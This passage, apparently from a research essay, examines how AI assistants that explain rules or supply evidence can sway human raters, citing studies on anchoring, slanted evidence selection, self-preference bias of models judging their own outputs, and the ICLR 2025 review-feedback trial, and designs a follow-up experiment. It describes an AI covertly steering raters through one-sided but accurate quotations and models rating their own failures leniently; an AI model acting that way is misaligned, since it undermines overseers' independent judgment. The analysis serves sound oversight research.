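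Adding a second AI as a checker doesn't solve the problem if the checker can see the first verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight language models, all older than the current best, to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. When the prompt said that the text was a revision and included a randomly chosen low earlier score, seven of the eight models gave lower scores. The largest average drop was 0.7 points. In another test, GPT-4.1 reviewed messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6 percent of them when it could not see the earlier label, but only 11.3 percent when it could. It also changed 17 of 167 correct judgments to match a wrong label in the prompt. An instruction to ignore earlier labels prevented the loss of accuracy in that test, but a similar instruction did not reduce the drop when GPT-4.1 scored a text. Removing the earlier verdict from the prompt is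 therefore safer.

### How much influence the choice of evidence keeps

The DeepMind results give a rough estimate of how much influence remains when the verdict is hidden. On the 280 sentences, unaided raters gave the same verdict as the AI about 58 percent of the time. This rose to about 62 percent when raters saw search results and quotations, and to about 74 percent when they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Evidence alone therefore raised agreement about a quarter as much as the fuller help did. The whole increase from evidence alone came from sentences on which the AI was right, so the remaining influence was mostly beneficial in this experiment.

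That estimate applies to an AI designed to select evidence fairly. The researchers trained it to search for information that supported or contradicted each claim, and they guaranteed that every quotation was verbatim. They did not test the effect of a slanted selection.

Suppose six reputable sources support a claim and four contradict it, and the AI shows the rater three of the ten. If it picks them at random, all three will support the claim one time in six. If it has judged the claim accurate and picks only sources that agree, all three will support the claim every time. The quotations are accurate either way, so the rater can't learn how the AI chose them by checking them. Under the DeepMind rubric, which counted a claim as accurate only if no reputable evidence contradicted it, leaving out the four opposing sources could decide the verdict.

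She could look for the missing sources herself, as the DeepMind raters were free to do. Every form of help slowed those raters, and search results and quotations were among those that slowed them most, perhaps because they were reading the linked pages. But the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study also did their own research, and it did not correct the AI's mistakes.

A one-sided selection of quotations can also reveal the withheld verdict. If all three quotations support a claim, a rater can easily guess the AI's view. Recchia and colleagues call it "implicit consultancy" when a rater is influenced by what she believes the AI would say, without having been told. Nobody asked the DeepMind raters whether they had guessed the verdicts, so it is unclear how well the verdicts were hidden.

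The choice of evidence can also convey an interpretation. In one example of the DeepMind assistant's output, the question was whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. The AI took "good source" to mean a significant share of an adult's daily requirement, so it searched for that requirement and quoted 40 milligrams. Another quotation compared strawberries with other berries, but none gave the amount in a normal serving, which someone else might have thought more relevant. A rater shown only the quotations would not see the AI's reasoning, but the figures would still fit some readings of "good source" better than others.

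Background information can influence readers even when it doesn't include the AI's verdict. Wang, Hee and colleagues found in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* that notes on a tweet's context led some readers to misclassify it, though the notes didn't say whether the tweet was hateful. GPT-3 wrote the notes as summaries, which gave it more room to shape readers' views than verbatim quotations would have. An AI limited to quotations could still choose which sources the rater reads first.

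## How help with a rule comes to influence the judgment, and how to test for it

An AI that only explains rules still has to choose what to explain, just as an AI that only shows evidence has to choose its sources. Suppose the rater reviews the father's conversation using an assistant that explains the dosing rule but never gives verdicts. The assistant's explanations could still influence her verdict at several points in the session, and every precaution against this has a drawback.

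### Choosing the clause and the examples

Suppose the dosing rule has a second sentence, "General information about medicines is allowed," and the assistant has read the conversation. If the assistant begins by explaining "individual", the rater starts by looking for a particular patient. If it begins with the second sentence, she starts by asking whether a range per kilogram is general information, which it could well be. Both explanations may be accurate. She may also suspect that the assistant chose the second sentence because of something in the reply.

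The organisation can prevent this by giving every rater the same explanation of the whole rule, approved by the rule's author. A fixed text is longer than most raters need, and experienced raters may not read it. It also leaves out whatever the author knows but hasn't written down. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, annotators who lacked such knowledge met with the criteria's creator to compare interpretations, and a fixed text can't replace that conversation.

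Examples used to explain a rule can also influence judgment. Schools that grade writing use sample essays, called anchor papers, to show what each score means. *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) compared two sets of anchor papers, one from the pupils' own grade and one from three grades, using the same rubric and the same pupils' writing. The scores differed, and so did the ranking of the pupils' work. If the anchor papers had only made raters stricter or more lenient, the ranking should have stayed roughly the same, so they probably also changed what raters valued.

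In the dosing case, the assistant might show the rater an example, labeled "violates", in which a mother gives her daughter's weight and receives a dose range per kilogram. The rater then only has to notice that the case resembles the example.

*Case Law Grounding* (2023) tested examples that software picked for their similarity to the case. Participants decided whether to remove Reddit comments or rated how toxic social media posts were, using either written rules or 15 similar past cases. In one version, the verdict had to follow from the past cases that the participant considered relevant. In four of the five groups, these verdicts matched the community's own decisions 16 to 23 percentage points more often than verdicts under written rules. When participants in those four groups saw the same cases but could decide freely, they did not do significantly better than with written rules. In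 the fifth, the free decisions were 20 points better.

The study had only 95 participants, so it could have missed moderate effects. But it suggests that similar examples help most when raters have to follow them, which is also when whoever selects the examples has the most influence.

An organisation can make its examples case-blind by choosing them before any conversation arrives, with equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable replies. However, the examples might not closely resemble the father's case.

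### How a question about meaning becomes a request for a verdict

Suppose the rater has read the approved explanation and is still unsure. She asks the assistant, which has not seen the conversation, what "individual" means in the rule. It answers that advice is individual when it concerns one person's treatment and not patients in general. She asks whether a dose range per kilogram can be individual. The assistant says yes, if someone could use the range to work out a particular patient's dose.

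She asks, "What if a parent has just said the child weighs 20 kilograms?" The assistant replies that the parent could then calculate the amount, so the range would count as individual. She asks whether it matters that the reply also suggests checking with a pharmacist, and the assistant says a referral doesn't take back the information the parent already has. She marks the conversation "violates".

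All four questions were about what the rule means, so a filter that blocked requests for verdicts would have let them through. But the second answer used the broad reading, which the author had never approved. The third question included the facts, and the fourth answer removed the best remaining argument for passing the reply.

Judge Newsom first asked a general question about "landscaping", but his second question was already about trampolines. In his Eleventh Circuit opinion, he concluded that the general question had been more appropriate. He also recommended that judges try several wordings, ask more than one model, and disclose every question and answer.

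However, one of his footnotes shows why people go beyond the general question. When he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", it described only a sled, although in parts of the United States the word also means a knitted cap. He concluded that users may have to adjust their questions to account for context. A judge who does this may have to reveal something about the case.

Case-blind help has the same weakness in borderline cases. If a reply tells a named patient to take 400 milligrams, a general explanation is enough, and the rater probably didn't need it. In the father's case, the rater struggles to decide how much a stated weight, a range and a referral count when they occur together. Ten yes-or-no features like these can combine in 1,024 ways, and no author will have considered them all. An explanation will address her combination only if its author foresaw it or somebody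 has told the assistant about the case. Raters also want help most in borderline cases. Most of the Snapchat moderators, for example, read the rule only when in doubt.

The assistant could respond to her third question without choosing a reading. Bard did something similar when Newsom asked it about the trampoline, giving a broad definition of landscaping that included the trampoline and a narrow one that excluded it. A rule assistant could do the same and send the question to the author. The rater would then have to wait, and an organisation with thousands of conversations to rate might not accept many delays.

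Logging the questions takes less work. The JudgeGPT researchers used logs to see what judges had asked, and the dosing rule's author could use logs to find the unauthorised second answer. But logging doesn't prevent the influence, and somebody has to read the logs. Raters who know a manager can see their questions may also ask fewer, including fewer useful ones.

### Strictness, memory and the assistant's own answers

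If the assistant ends its explanation with the harmless-sounding advice "when in doubt, protect the patient", it is telling the rater to fail every close case. In the threshold model, this advice lowers the threshold for a violation without changing what "individual" means.

The author could test a draft explanation on old conversations before releasing it. Dietz's annotation tool includes a similar check, but that check previews a model's matches, and people may respond differently to a phrase like "protect the patient". The author would therefore need to test the explanation on people, and a reliable test requires hundreds of verdicts.

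As another precaution, the rater can record the facts before she gets any help with the rule. If she has already noted that the father gave a weight and that the reply mentioned a pharmacist, a later explanation can't make her overlook either fact, though it can still change how strictly she judges them. But she may not know which facts matter until she understands the rule. A form with set questions would help, but the questions are themselves an explanation of the rule. If the form includes a question about whether the user gave a weight but none about whether the reply recommended a pharmacist, it already biases her towards "violates".

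Help can also influence cases that the rater hasn't seen yet. Suppose she remembers the assistant's answer about ranges and applies it to the other 79 replies of the same kind. She has no reason to ask again, so the log contains only one conversation about an interpretation that decided 80 verdicts.

People who build such tools usually want the help to last. Bai and colleagues suggest that their writing tool, which lets users click on a score to read why their text received it and not a higher one, may teach skills that carry over to later writing. But the user learns the criterion together with the AI's verdict on her own work, so a wrong reading of the criterion could carry over too. If the dosing rule's author later corrects an answer, the organisation should tell every rater who received the original answer and recheck the verdicts they have given since. The longer the mistake goes unnoticed,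 the more verdicts will need rechecking.

A different problem arises if the assistant runs on the same model as the chatbot that answered the father, because it is then explaining the rule that will be used to judge its own model's output. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI systems as judges, which don't show how those systems would explain a rule.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models check outputs against lists of yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria were completely objective, such as a ban on commas. For each model, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures. On instruction-following tests, this ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 models, but significantly so for only two. On programming tests, GPT-5's ratio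 was about 20, although 97 percent of its verdicts were correct.

On medical conversations, several models were harder on their own replies than on others', while GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of models. The bias was worse for criteria that penalise a reply for doing something, as the dosing rule does.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent bias in newer models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, they had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all eight answers to each, without telling them which model wrote which answer. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The bias remained when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, so it doesn't depend on how a model reads a written standard.

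A model whose replies often include ranges per kilogram would plausibly also explain "individual" narrowly, but this hasn't been tested. The organisation can reduce this risk by using a model from another developer to explain the rule. A panel of models may also help. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

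The organisation could also use separate assistants for the rule and the facts. One would explain the rule without seeing the conversation. The other would read the conversation and answer set questions, such as whether the user described a particular patient, without seeing the explanation. A bad explanation then couldn't affect the fact assistant's answers. But the fact assistant couldn't recognise that something outside its questions mattered, such as a link to a dose calculator. The rater could also still pass facts from one assistant to the other, as she did when she mentioned the 20 kilograms.

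### The peer-review trial at ICLR 2025

All these precautions limit what the AI sees or when the rater consults it. An alternative is to let the AI see everything but comment only on how the rater has explained her judgment. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, tried this with its peer reviewers in late 2024.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that read a submitted paper and a reviewer's comments on it. The agent did not see the reviewer's scores and was instructed to ignore any comment that mentioned one. About an hour after the reviewer submitted the review, the agent could send private suggestions that asked for more detail where a criticism was vague, pointed to passages that might answer a question, or objected to unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore these suggestions.

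The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. Some of the selected reviews needed no feedback, and in a few cases the feedback failed automatic quality checks, so 18,946 reviewers received feedback.

| Outcome | Selected for feedback | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Revised the review | 26.6% (of those who received feedback) | 9.4% |
| Changed at least one score before the authors replied | 8.1% | 7.5% |
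| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The reviews themselves seem to have improved. Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. These reviews all came from people who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't apply to the typical recipient.

The effect on verdicts was small at most. The share of reviewers who changed a score differed between the groups by about six in a thousand, which was statistically significant. Neither the average change in scores nor the acceptance rate differed significantly. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar consider the acceptance result consistent with the agent's purpose, which was to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against papers.

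The result is consistent with that, but it doesn't rule out a meaningful effect. The researchers divided the papers into equal thirds, in which none, half or all of the reviews were selected for feedback. Comparing the roughly 3,850 papers in the first third with the 7,700 in the other two gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points for the difference in acceptance rates.

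That range includes the effect reported in *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), which compared similar papers from the previous year's conference. It estimated that an AI-assisted review raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, and by 4.9 points for borderline papers. The AI-assisted reviews were not randomly assigned, and AI had probably helped to write them, which gives it more influence than giving feedback on a finished review.

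The agent had instructions to check comments about weaknesses and ignore comments about strengths, which may also have slanted the reviews, because reviewers had to defend their criticisms but not their praise. This could have made reviewers more lenient by prompting them to drop weak objections, or harsher by prompting them to strengthen the objections they kept. A similar assistant for the dosing rule should ask the rater which words in the reply led to her verdict, and should do so for both "violates" and "does not violate".

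As well as commenting on form, the agent sometimes helped reviewers with facts, though Thakkar and colleagues report that this was rare. In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

The trial shows that an AI can read a whole case and improve how people explain their judgments with little or no change in the verdicts, so the input condition is not the only way to limit influence. But the reviewers received the feedback after they had chosen their scores, whereas a rater would receive an explanation of the dosing rule before she decides. Nobody explained the reviewing criteria to the reviewers, either.

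### The missing experiment

The experiments on jury instructions varied the explanation of a rule, and the DeepMind study varied the help with facts. An experiment that varied both could show whether they influence raters in different ways. It would randomly assign each rater to one of four explanations of the dosing rule:

- no explanation, only the rule's text
- an explanation by the rule's author
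- an explanation by an AI that has seen only the rule
- an explanation by an AI that has also read the conversation, with instructions not to give a verdict

Half of the raters in each group would also receive evidence-only help, which is passages from the conversation and from a medical reference book, making eight groups in total. All raters who get evidence should see the same passages, so that the passages don't vary with the explanation. Each source should supply several explanations of similar length, because a single unlucky phrase could otherwise determine the result.

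There should be two kinds of conversation. For *settled* conversations, the author decides the correct verdict before the experiment and keeps it sealed. For *open* conversations, the author confirms that the rule permits either verdict, and the author's explanation doesn't address the disputed point. Open conversations make the effect condition testable. They leave no misreading to correct, so any systematic change in their verdicts is unwanted influence.

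The experiment should measure three things separately.

To test comprehension, raters would apply the rule to short descriptions of new cases. Asking them whether they understand it isn't enough. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, annotators who had AI suggestions reported understanding their task better, but they failed comprehension checks about as often as annotators without suggestions. Questions asked before the verdict may teach raters the rule, while answers given afterwards may be attempts to justify the verdict, so half of the raters should answer before and half after.

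*Findings of fact.* After reading the explanation, raters would record whether the user described a particular patient, whether the reply gave a range by weight and whether it stated an amount. This order is needed to detect whether the explanation changes what they find. A few conversations should contain a debatable fact, such as the remark about "a boy of about that size". Recording facts may itself affect verdicts, so a separate group should give only a verdict.

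*Verdicts.* If an explanation changes verdicts but not comprehension or findings, it has probably changed how strictly raters apply the rule.

Suppose 16 percent of raters without an explanation mark a conversation "violates", the same as the conviction rate under the standard instruction in Cicchini and White's first experiment. An increase to 24 percent would be large enough to matter. It corresponds to a threshold drop of about 0.29 standard deviations, slightly less than either of their experiments implied. The number of people needed in each group is

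*n* = [*z*₁√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is 0.16, *p*₂ is 0.24 and *p̄* is their average, 0.20. A two-sided significance level of 5 percent makes *z*₁ 1.96, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the change (80 percent power) makes *z*₂ 0.84. The numerator is then about 2.50 and the denominator is 0.0064, so *n* is about 390. Eight groups would need about 3,120 people if each person judged one conversation.

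The Wisconsin Supreme Court objected that the jury experiments tested only one case, and the same objection would apply to an experiment that used only one conversation. Having each rater judge several conversations would answer this objection and require fewer people, but it would require more verdicts because verdicts by the same person tend to resemble each other. If each rater judged ten similar conversations and the correlation between her verdicts was 0.1, the experiment would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many verdicts, or about 740 verdicts from 74 people in each group. If an explanation's effect varied greatly between conversations, the researchers would also need more conversations.

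Testing whether evidence changes the effect of an explanation requires comparing two differences instead of two groups, so detecting an 8-point gap between those differences would take about twice as many people in each group.

Each of the four views predicts a different pattern of results.

| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Case-blind AI explanations improve comprehension and correct verdicts on settled conversations, without changing findings of fact or verdicts on open ones | AI explains the rules and people find the facts |
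| Accurate explanations change verdicts on open conversations, even when the AI has not seen the case | Interpreting a rule already decides cases |
| Evidence improves findings without changing verdicts on open conversations, while AI explanations change those verdicts and the author's explanation does not | People keep the criteria and AI helps with the facts |
| Raters do best on settled conversations with evidence and an explanation by an AI that has read the case, and unwanted influence occurs only on open ones | AI helps with both, and the organisation sends open cases to the author |

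The last pattern would support routing cases but would not be evidence about debate. Testing debate would require another group of raters who read opposing explanations. The researchers could measure how long an explanation's influence lasts by having the same raters judge new conversations a week later without any help.

The view that AI can safely explain rules is the hardest to confirm, because it implies no change on open conversations, and failing to detect a change doesn't show that there wasn't one. With 390 single verdicts per group, even a measured change of zero would be compatible with a true change of about 5 points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to 2 points would take roughly 2,600 people per group. The researchers would therefore have to decide beforehand how much influence an organisation could tolerate.
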